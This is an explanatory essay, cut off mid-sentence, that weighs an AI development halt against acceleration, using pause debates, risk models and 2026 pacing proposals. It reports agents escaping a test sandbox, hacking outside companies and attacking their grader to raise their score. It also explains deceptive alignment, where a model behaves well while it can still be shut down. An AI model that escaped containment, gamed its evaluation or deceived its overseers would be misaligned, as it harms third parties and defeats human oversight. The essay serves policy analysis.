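# Faster AI Development with Incentives for Alignment Research, or a Halt: Which Is Safer?

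## What are the options, and what is the argument against a halt?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies make their most capable systems by training them, which means running a very large computation over text and other data. The result is a model, a program whose abilities its developers can test but did not write line by line. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable models. Several of their leaders, and many of their critics, think a capable enough system could cause a catastrophe by escaping its developers' control or by helping someone build a biological weapon. They disagree about whether slower development would make such a catastrophe more or less likely.

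Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. Capability research makes systems able to do more, whatever goals they pursue. The two overlap because a method that gets a model to follow instructions also makes it more useful and easier to sell. The frontier is the most capable systems at a given time and their developers.

The dispute is about the total probability of catastrophe across all future years. A policy that makes next year safer can still raise that total if it makes some later year much more dangerous. Economic gains and losses matter here only to the extent that they change this probability.

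### Four options on one scale

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on whether to pause AI. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the contributions on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant. Much of the later argument has the same problem, so this section sets out the main policies from most to least restrictive.

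| Option | What stops | What continues | Who pays for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended halt | Development of systems more capable than today's, with no end date | Use of existing models, and research on them | Mostly governments and donors; developers only as far as the law or their current products require |
| Temporary halt | The same development, for a set time or until regulators meet a condition | Use of existing models, research on them, usually chip-making | Developers that expect to resume, plus any public money attached to the rule |
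| Pacing | Nothing for good; developers wait, or hold a model back, until safeguards catch up | Capability research at a lower rate | Developers, as the price of going on |
| Acceleration with safety incentives | Nothing | Capability research at full speed | Developers, because grants, prizes, customers or courts make it worth their while |

Few advocates of a halt have said who would pay for safety work during one. It would have to be someone who still had both an income and a reason to spend it on safety.

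The 2023 debaters agreed more on how a halt would work. Governments would ban models trained with more computing power than a set limit, usually the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They would leave smaller models alone or have an agency license them. They would track high-performance chips to catch domestic violations, and refuse to export those chips to countries that didn't join the halt.

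There are several kinds of temporary halt. The simplest stops everyone for six months, starting now. A "surgical" pause starts just before systems become dangerous, because researchers learn more from advanced models. It lasts about as long as the front-runner's lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. If Western companies were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the companies would stop for slightly less than two years. A leading company could do this alone by giving up its lead. Astral Codex Ten points out the weakness of this plan, which is that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the lead is. A "regulatory" pause lasts until an agency exists that can test new models for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

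Pacing is the newest of the four as a political programme. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, uses the word to mean a rate of progress that gives companies enough time to align and safeguard their models and lets outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He says explicitly that he does not mean a halt. However, his later proposals for legislation would let regulators block the training of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards. If no developer could ever build those safeguards, the rule would amount to an open-ended halt.

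### The case for acceleration

People who fear a catastrophe but oppose a halt usually argue by comparing a halt with the alternatives, not by defending speed for its own sake. Their argument has five premises.

1. Alignment research needs frontier models. Researchers find out how systems go wrong by studying systems that go wrong, and a halt leaves them with the old ones. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, pointed to the years before capable language models existed. Alignment researchers then worked largely from the armchair, and in her view some of their theories still mislead the field.

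2. A halt removes the money and the motive. Frontier developers pay for safety work out of commercial funds, and they do so partly because they expect to build something more powerful next. Without a next model, that reason weakens and investors may leave. Belrose also expected regulators to demand approval of safety experiments, in case the results raised capability as well, and approval takes time.

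3. A halt moves development to less careful actors. The companies that care most about safety are the likeliest to obey. Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would use hardware in countries outside the pause, that the least cautious researchers would go to work for companies there, and that the governments of those countries would invest heavily while they had the chance. The size of the danger depends on how far behind the rivals are, which for China ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at roughly six to seven months.

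4. Progress jumps when a halt ends, or the halt never ends. Chips go on improving while training stands still, so an overhang builds up: unused computing power or know-how that developers can exploit all at once when the ban lifts. A sudden jump leaves less time to find and fix faults than gradual progress does. If politicians avoid the jump by never lifting the ban, they must enforce it against ever cheaper hardware. Matthew Barnett, another opponent in 2023, noted that supposedly temporary moratoria, on above-ground nuclear tests and on some genetic engineering, had become permanent.

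5. Incentives can make developers do enough safety work at speed. The best-known mechanism is one that Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how it works in hiring. A recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice; Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies that he or she turned down; after a few such messages those companies take an interest in the practice too. Customers and the press sometimes exert the same pressure.

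If alignment research declines without new models and funding, a halt adds little safety. If development moves abroad, or speeds up sharply after the halt, a halt adds danger. These are arguments against a halt, but they don't show that faster development is safe. Only the claim about incentives could show that, and Astral Codex Ten's account of the 2023 debate barely mentions it. Amodei, who supplies some of the evidence for this claim, does not draw the accelerationist conclusion. He says that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

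Pacing also avoids much of the argument against a halt. Researchers keep getting new models, developers keep their income, and fewer chips sit unused until a ban lifts. The remaining worry is that rivals will not slow down.

### The case for slowing

Advocates of slowing argue that AI is advancing faster than people can understand it or governments can respond. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a loop called recursive self-improvement. If each model shortens the work on the next while people still need months to understand what they have built, poorly understood capabilities will accumulate. Government is slower still. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another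 tree, and notes that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An accelerationist can reply that AI will speed up alignment research too. The case for slowing therefore also depends on the claim that checking a system's goals is harder to automate than improving its abilities, or at least will be automated later.

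Competition makes the gap worse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its headline from a standard problem in game theory. Suppose every company would prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slows alone loses customers and staff to the rest. Each then does best by keeping its pace whatever the others do, so all of them go faster than they want. OpenAI has described its own position in nearly these terms. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its September pause in training came at a "real competitive cost", and reports its statement that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. These statements are self-interested, but they are direct evidence against the idea that the market already rewards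 safety.

Engineers normally learn by letting things break and repairing them, but this does not work for errors they cannot survive or undo. An AI system that understood its situation might behave well under test, while its developers could still switch it off, and pursue other goals once they could not. This is called deceptive alignment. If it occurs, good test results are no longer reassuring, and the first clear evidence of failure might come too late to act on. Those who take deceptive alignment most seriously tend to want a total halt, because they think a regulator could not tell a safe system from one that was behaving well only until it could no longer be switched off. In the 2023 debate, several people raised this objection to Belrose's optimism about well-behaved chatbots, and Astral Codex Ten records the question as unresolved.

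None of this settles how much to slow AI development. The argument also depends on someone using the extra time well, and opinion on whether that would happen has changed considerably since 2023.

### From the 2023 letter to the Hugging Face breach

The first large public demand for a halt was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Thousands of people signed its call for a six-month pause. When West set up his debate later that year, he could not find a participant to defend a plain six-month pause. People who favored quite different policies had signed the letter as a compromise. Many thought the pause would have changed nothing, because companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway.

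Belrose and Barnett argued against a pause, though Barnett was open to a licensing system. David Manheim wanted a regulatory agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and a pause until it was ready. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop that might last decades. Holly Elmore argued for taking the case to the public and led protests outside a Meta office. Quintin Pope feared the concentration of power most, and opposed rules that would entrench a few large companies.

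The sharpest exchanges were about treaties. Gerald Monroe argued that the spread of nuclear weapons proved a moratorium was impossible. Manheim replied that arms treaties had limited the number of nuclear states, and cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. He concluded that a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought, and that the two camps differed mostly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of those who didn't were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. If he was right, evidence can change people's minds, and some evidence did so in 2026.

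On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a locked testing environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and Axios describes the attack as an autonomous effort to score higher on the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of faster AI development, said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". He also said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

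A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. They asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, which is a narrower request than a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, a prospect that the breach made easier to take seriously.

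### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident. The attack did little damage, but the combination of traits alarmed him: many agents acted as one devoted group, sacrificed themselves for it, went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation to support this. He did not think OpenAI alone was at fault, because similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

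Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to inspect both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei did not want China to overtake the United States in the meantime, so he backed limits on Chinese access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and stronger protection against the theft of models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

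In the essay, Amodei also responds to the accelerationists' first premise. He agrees that a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment was like doing human psychology on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the need for capable models to study is a much weaker reason not to pause today than it was in 2023.

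Altman wrote the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, posted that Amodei was right, but named no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions against reading either reply as a full endorsement. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress have largely followed him. The White House has set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it, though it doesn't commit either government to slow AI development.

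### Where the parties stood in December 2026

On 30 November Amodei returned with five principles for an American law:

- Companies would assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block dangerous ones.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
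- Regulators could hold back any model that crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, although smaller experiments continued.

Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto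 puede superar la IA a las personas* finds that the main difference between the two plans is who decides. OpenAI relies on agreement among laboratories, while Anthropic relies on law. OpenAI has not said who would check compliance, so the prisoner's dilemma remains largely unresolved.

The November elections improved the chance of a law, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want more than pacing. They have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling for the bill's passage, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

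Other critics think Anthropic is protecting its position. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, presents the plan as a way to place every competitor under inspectors with ties to Anthropic, just after the company's stock-market flotation at a value of about $1.5 trillion. The suspicion has some basis in the plan's design, because whoever licenses the testers gains power over the whole industry. But slower progress could still lower the risk of catastrophe even if Anthropic profits from it.

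Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, criticises from the opposite side in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports the five principles but doubts that they would constrain companies, because a reluctant company could game its risk reports and evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. He also questions Amodei's statement that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely; he says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would, his objection is about enforcement, and a good enough treaty would answer it. If he would not, he either values the benefits above the added risk or thinks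 the world is safer with advanced AI than without it, even with nobody left to race.

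## Can faster progress lower the total risk of catastrophe?

The simplest reason to think that faster progress could be safer is that a dangerous period does less damage if it is short. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have turned this idea into a formal argument. The mathematics holds under their assumptions, but the argument is harder to apply to AI because it depends on safety progress speeding up along with capability, and it is much weaker if the danger comes from building new systems.

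### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. The sum of the hazard over a period is the cumulative risk, X. The probability of surviving the period is

S = exp(−X)

which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −X. Cumulative risk is not a probability, and it can go above 1. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a small example. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The answer is a little under 12 because a world that ends in March cannot end again in April.

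To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the world must pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 2 percent a year and is safe afterward. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of survival is about 37 percent. If faster progress shortens it to 25 years, the chance is about 61 percent. The total risk falls because there are fewer dangerous years, even though each one is as dangerous as before.

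This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the world is safe afterward. If the hazard stays at 2 percent forever, or at any other constant above zero, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. Long-term survival requires the hazard to fall toward zero fast enough for its sum over time to stay finite. Philosophers call a temporary dangerous stage like this a "time of perils".

Faster progress shortens exposure only to state risk, the danger that accrues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Step risk, which some authors call transition risk, is the danger that comes with each advance to a new level. Gan takes this distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and applies it to AI. A model in use poses state risk, because each further month gives it another opportunity to do something its developers did not want. Training a stronger model whose properties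 nobody yet knows poses step risk, which in Gan's version depends on how far the frontier moves and not on how fast. On this account, slower development spreads the same gain over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A pause stops step risk from accruing, but state risk continues. This argument does not count the safety research that could take place in the extra time.

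### The argument for speed

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They start with state risk alone, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. The rate is always above zero, and it may rise or fall as A increases, since people invent vaccines as well as pathogens. They assume that technology keeps advancing.

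The obvious way to calculate cumulative risk is to add up the hazard year by year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up by level of technology instead. This works because the world passes through each level exactly once. The risk it runs at a level is the hazard there multiplied by the time it spends there, and that time is one divided by the speed of progress:

X = ∫ hazard(A) × (1 ÷ speed at A) dA

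In this form, faster progress through a range of levels reduces that range's contribution to cumulative risk and leaves the others unchanged, so the total falls. On a graph of hazard against time, a sudden leap from one level to a higher one removes the part of the curve between them and shifts everything after it to the left. People alive at the time may see the hazard rise over the coming year because a dangerous technology has arrived early, even though cumulative risk has fallen.

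The one exception is when the hazard never falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. A temporary acceleration then makes no difference, because catastrophe happens eventually anyway, but a permanent acceleration might still help. For illustration, suppose the hazard is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. Cumulative risk is infinite if A grows as 1 + t, where t is time, but it is 1 if A grows as (1 + t)², which gives a 37 percent chance of survival.

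The same reasoning counts against permanent stagnation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might have been much lower then than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization again. If the world kept repeating that century, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe. The essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* accepts that standing still has its own dangers, but leaves open whether they exceed those of progress in any particular case.

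In this model, faster progress lowers the total risk only if it also brings forward everything that comes later. If a developer reaches a dangerous level a year early and the next, safer level arrives no sooner, the world spends an extra year in danger. This could happen with AI if developers rushed to build very capable systems and a chip shortage or a panicked ban then stalled progress just after the dangerous models appeared.

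### Why a richer society might buy more safety

So far nothing explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason in a second model, where a planner can give up consumption for safety. Technology at level A would let society consume A. The planner lets it consume only a fraction x of that and gives up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is proportional to

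A^α × x^β

The exponent α measures how quickly danger grows with technology if policy stays the same. The exponent β measures how much danger falls when society consumes less of what it could. In the model, α must be positive, and β must be larger than both α and 1. Because β is above 1, safety spending has diminishing returns.

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and policy does not change, the hazard doubles too. But if society holds its consumption at the old level and puts the entire gain into safety, x halves, x² falls to a quarter, and the hazard falls to half its old value. Whenever β exceeds α, a society can more than offset the danger of new technology without becoming poorer. This result depends heavily on the assumption that β exceeds α. If β is no larger than α, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero, and the speed of growth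 makes no difference.

This trade can be worthwhile for the planner because extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot of it, and a richer future is a greater loss. At low levels of technology, the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. After a certain date, cutting x becomes worthwhile and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer. Aschenbrenner had found a similar curve in an early solo draft, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019). He stresses in *Securing posterity*, an article for general readers in Works in Progress, that risk can fall this way even in an impatient society.

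In the model, a rich society does not always spend enough on safety. Another parameter, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the chance of long-term survival is above zero only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise the planner keeps accepting danger in exchange for more consumption, and the hazard falls too slowly or settles at a constant. The paper uses 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

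When γ is above 1, faster growth lowers state risk in two ways. The world still spends less time at each level. A planner who expects faster growth also has more to lose, so they set safety policy at least as strictly as they would under slower growth, even before growth speeds up.

The simulation starts in 1949 and puts the present at year 75, with technology growing at 2 percent a year and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of survival from today onward is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Under these parameters, the hazard's long-run decline after the peak is only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. The dispute over AI, however, mostly concerns the next few years. AI might raise economic growth far above 2 percent and strengthen the wealth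 effect, but the added wealth would still have to change safety policy before the dangerous systems arrived.

### When safety keeps its own clock

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own argument. The result without policy needs what they call a "perfectly balanced acceleration", in which everything that affects the hazard moves faster together. Suppose instead that safety improves on a fixed timetable, as it might if it depended on slow institutions. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, safety measures divide the hazard by (1 + t)², and the hazard rate at time t is

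(1 + t)^(k − 2)

For k below 1, the sum over all future time is 1/(1 − k), which gives the following chances of survival at different speeds.

| Speed of technology, k | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | about 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 13.5% |
| 0.8 | 5 | about 0.7% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

These percentages are also illustrative. The hazard starts at 1 per unit of time, which is unrealistically high if the unit is a year, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful. Each increase in speed makes survival less likely. Stagnation is the safest option in this table, but only because safety keeps improving while technology stands still.

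If the safety timetable in the k = 0.5 row runs at double speed along with the technology, cumulative risk falls from 2 to 1 and the chance of survival rises from 13.5 to 37 percent. Speeding up technology alone, to k = 0.8, cuts the chance of survival to 0.7 percent.

If safety measures divide the hazard by (1 + t)^m, where m = 2 in the paper's example, cumulative risk is 1/(m − k − 1), as long as m is greater than k + 1. The risk depends only on the difference between m and k, so if faster technology raises k, safety has to speed up enough to raise m by the same amount to keep the risk the same. If k rises from 0.5 to 0.8, m has to rise from 2 to 2.3.

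For AI, k is the growth of capability and m is everything that makes capable systems safer, including alignment research, testing, regulation and the ability of institutions to react. Some of these would speed up with AI, but others, such as legislation and outside evaluation, probably would not. Accelerationists who rely on Trammell and Aschenbrenner have to argue that the slow parts are unimportant or can be sped up. Incentives for safety work are meant to raise m. Without them, faster development raises k but may not raise m.

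### Step risk

The case for speed is weaker when the danger comes from the advance itself. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the example of "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact". They model the hazard, or risk at a given moment, as rising with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. When they add up this risk across levels of technology, the total depends on speed raised to the power ζ − 1. Faster progress therefore lowers the total if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

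Suppose a stretch of progress carries a cumulative step risk of 0.5 at the current speed, which means a 61 percent chance of surviving it. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed leaves the risk unchanged, because the same dangerous experiments happen in half the time. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed also doubles the cumulative risk to 1, and the chance of survival falls to 37 percent. If ζ is 0.5, the cumulative risk falls to about 0.35 and the chance of survival rises to about 70 percent. These numbers are again only illustrative.

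The Stanford economist Charles Jones has published models of risky technology, including one of AI, that amount to the case ζ = 1. In these models, each proportional advance carries the same risk whether it comes sooner or later, so the total risk depends on how many advances society makes before stopping. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please! that favors speed, summarizes Jones as recommending great caution about pushing AI forward for economic benefits alone, unless AI could also lengthen human lives. That recommendation is partly a judgment about which gains are worth a risk of extinction. In his model, the total probability of catastrophe is the same whether society accelerates or only postpones the same steps. A permanent halt lowers it, because the later steps never happen.

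Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration has no direct effect on total risk in Jones's models, and say that slight changes could make it raise or lower the total. There is a plausible reason to expect ζ to be above 1 for AI. A developer that trains several generations in quick succession will repeat mistakes that it could have found and corrected by studying each model before training the next.

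The authors find that good policy could offset this. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total step risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). In their simulation, this threshold is 5, far above 1. However, they warn that their formula exaggerates the effect because it treats a single safety measure as protection against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for pathogens does work like that, since one program covers all the laboratories in a city, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety involves both kinds of measure. A good method for reading a model's internal states might serve many developers, but somebody has to test every new model separately.

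Most real situations combine state risk and step risk, so an intermediate speed can be safest. Suppose a stretch of progress takes T years, state risk is 2 percent a year, and step risk totals 2/T, so halving the time doubles the step risk (the case ζ = 2). Taking ten years gives a cumulative risk of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and a 67 percent chance of survival. The chance falls to 61 percent if the progress takes five or twenty years, and to 35 percent if it takes two or fifty.

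A revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), centers on this idea. Its December 2025 abstract concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The 2024 version went further and concluded that acceleration typically increases risk only when policy fails badly or when the acceleration is itself a direct source of danger. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes the revised paper on how a best speed can arise, then tells executives that risk "is outrun" and never removed by waiting. This does not follow, because a best speed above zero makes stopping forever a mistake, but the current pace of AI could still be well above it.

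### How much does a delay cost?

The models also provide a way to compare the risk a temporary halt adds with the risk it might remove. If nothing else changes, the added risk is the annual hazard during the halt multiplied by the halt's length in years. At the 0.1 percent a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a ten-year halt adds 1 percentage point to cumulative risk. If the later step to much more capable AI carried a 10 percent risk, safety work during the halt would have to reduce that risk by a tenth, to 9 percent, for the halt to break even.

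If the world's state risk were 1 percent a year, a ten-year delay would add about 10 percentage points of risk, and the safety work would have to remove the whole step risk to offset that. The answer therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the present situation is. People who worry most about the AI systems already in use, or about nuclear war and engineered pandemics that better AI might help prevent, have a reason to want a short transition, while those who think present dangers are small compared with those of the coming models have a reason to take more time.

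These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set up their simulation using the 0.1 percent, an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. The figure is not specific to AI. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, though he calculates how much delay different assumptions would require.

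In the model, a permanent halt makes eventual catastrophe certain because the state risk never stops adding up. But at a constant 0.1 percent a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is a thousand years, so this result is of little use in judging a halt of five or ten years.

### Is anyone the planner?

The wealth effect depends on someone who weighs the danger to everyone and can act on it. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected to Aschenbrenner's first draft that states spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear that a rival will conquer them, and may go on doing so however rich they become. Companies can be in the same position. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market firms race toward human-level AI even when reaching it has a negative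 expected value for them. More wealth in such a market might only pay for a faster race.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer this partly by limiting their claim. Their result can hold even if the planner is quite impatient and cares little about distant generations. But they acknowledge that bad policy can weaken or overturn it. For slower progress to be safer, they say, a policy failure would have to be severe and long-lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of people becoming richer and more careful sooner.

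Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own appendix contains some evidence of a severe policy failure. They use an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over the next decade would cut the probability of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. They calculate that this spending is about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption over those years, yet would remove more than 5 percent of the risk. They cite the estimate to show that safety spending has diminishing returns, but a planner like the one in their model would be unlikely to have left such a cheap reduction in risk unfunded. If the estimate is roughly right, current governments are far from the policy that makes acceleration look safest. It is harder to say whether the failure will last, since a frightening incident can change policy faster than a gradual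 rise in income does.

### Is the dangerous period temporary?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions the belief that present danger makes reducing risk now enormously valuable. If the danger continues, a catastrophe averted this century may happen in the next. The belief makes most sense if the danger is temporary, and Thorstad doubts the arguments that it is. He considers the Kuznets curve the best of these arguments but still finds it unconvincing, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. In Aschenbrenner's earlier model, consumption drove the danger, and a society could become safer by consuming less. But Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks come from the growth of technology itself.

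Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their later model survives this criticism. In that model, new technology directly raises the hazard if society keeps consuming the same fraction of what it could, but good policy still lowers the hazard eventually. This answers part of Thorstad's objection, but the result still depends on the assumption that β exceeds α, meaning that a society willing to give up enough consumption can always offset the danger that new technology adds. That seems reasonable for pollution or laboratory accidents. Alignment might be different, because it could require an idea that nobody has had yet, and extra money does not reliably produce one. Someone who thinks this about AI will see no reason to expect the hazard to fall as the world gets richer.

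### Choosing what to speed up

Differential technological development means speeding up technologies that lower the hazard and holding back those that raise it, rather than speeding or slowing everything together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccine research while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well lower the risk of pandemics more than any change in the overall pace of research. They also limit their main result to movement along the path that technology would have taken anyway. If a government subsidy makes a dangerous technology arrive early but the matching protection arrives no sooner, their model does not imply a lower total risk.

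The fixed-clock calculation shows why this approach is attractive. With k = 0.5 and m = 2, the chance of survival is 13.5 percent. Stopping the growth of technology raises it to 37 percent, and so does raising m to 2.5 without changing that growth. Adding a unit of safety progress has exactly the same effect as removing a unit of capability. A halt and a large program of alignment research could therefore reduce risk equally, so the choice depends on which is easier to bring about and which is more likely to backfire.

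*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that several years of such selective development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. It also concludes that if richer societies rationally care more about survival and less about extra income, societies that are already rich should give safety more weight relative to growth. This wealth effect can justify hurrying toward a safer future, but it can equally justify accepting slower growth now in a rich country.

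Selective development is difficult where alignment and capability research overlap, because funding alignment research can then speed up capability research too. Conversely, limits on capability may hold back tools that safety researchers and vaccine developers need. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would support measures to reduce risk that are narrowly targeted and do little to slow broader progress. A limit on training frontier models could qualify if existing models were already good enough for most medical and safety work, but not if the next few generations would make that work much faster.

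## Does alignment research need more capable models?

In 2023, Belrose argued against a pause on the grounds that alignment researchers learn from errors in working models. A pause would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought developers could already align those models fairly well, so researchers would have had few errors to learn from.

Belrose's evidence was the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers mostly wrote theory and ran small experiments in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding some results and not others. She wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, had admitted that its efforts failed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed machines that learn what a person wants by treating each task as a game the two play together, but she thought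 the idea had mattered little for modern language models. She suspected that the theorists had done net harm, for example by spreading the belief that an AI would rigidly maximize a fixed goal. She predicted that a pause would bring another "winter", in which plausible speculation would become orthodoxy because nobody could test it.

This history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the early theorists had no capable models, while researchers during a halt could keep using every model that already existed. A halt in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, and a halt today would leave them with systems that can run experiments on their own. The theorists also described deceptive alignment before any model was capable of it, and developers now test for it.

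Belrose's argument combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that new models fail in new ways, which nobody can study until those models exist. The second is that new models are better tools for alignment research. The third is that researchers have already learned most of what they can from older models.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

The claim about better tools has gained the most support since 2023. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do alignment research without a person directing them. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten kinds of failure that already had benchmarks (standard tests). These included deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and sycophancy, where a model abandons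 a true answer to agree with the user.

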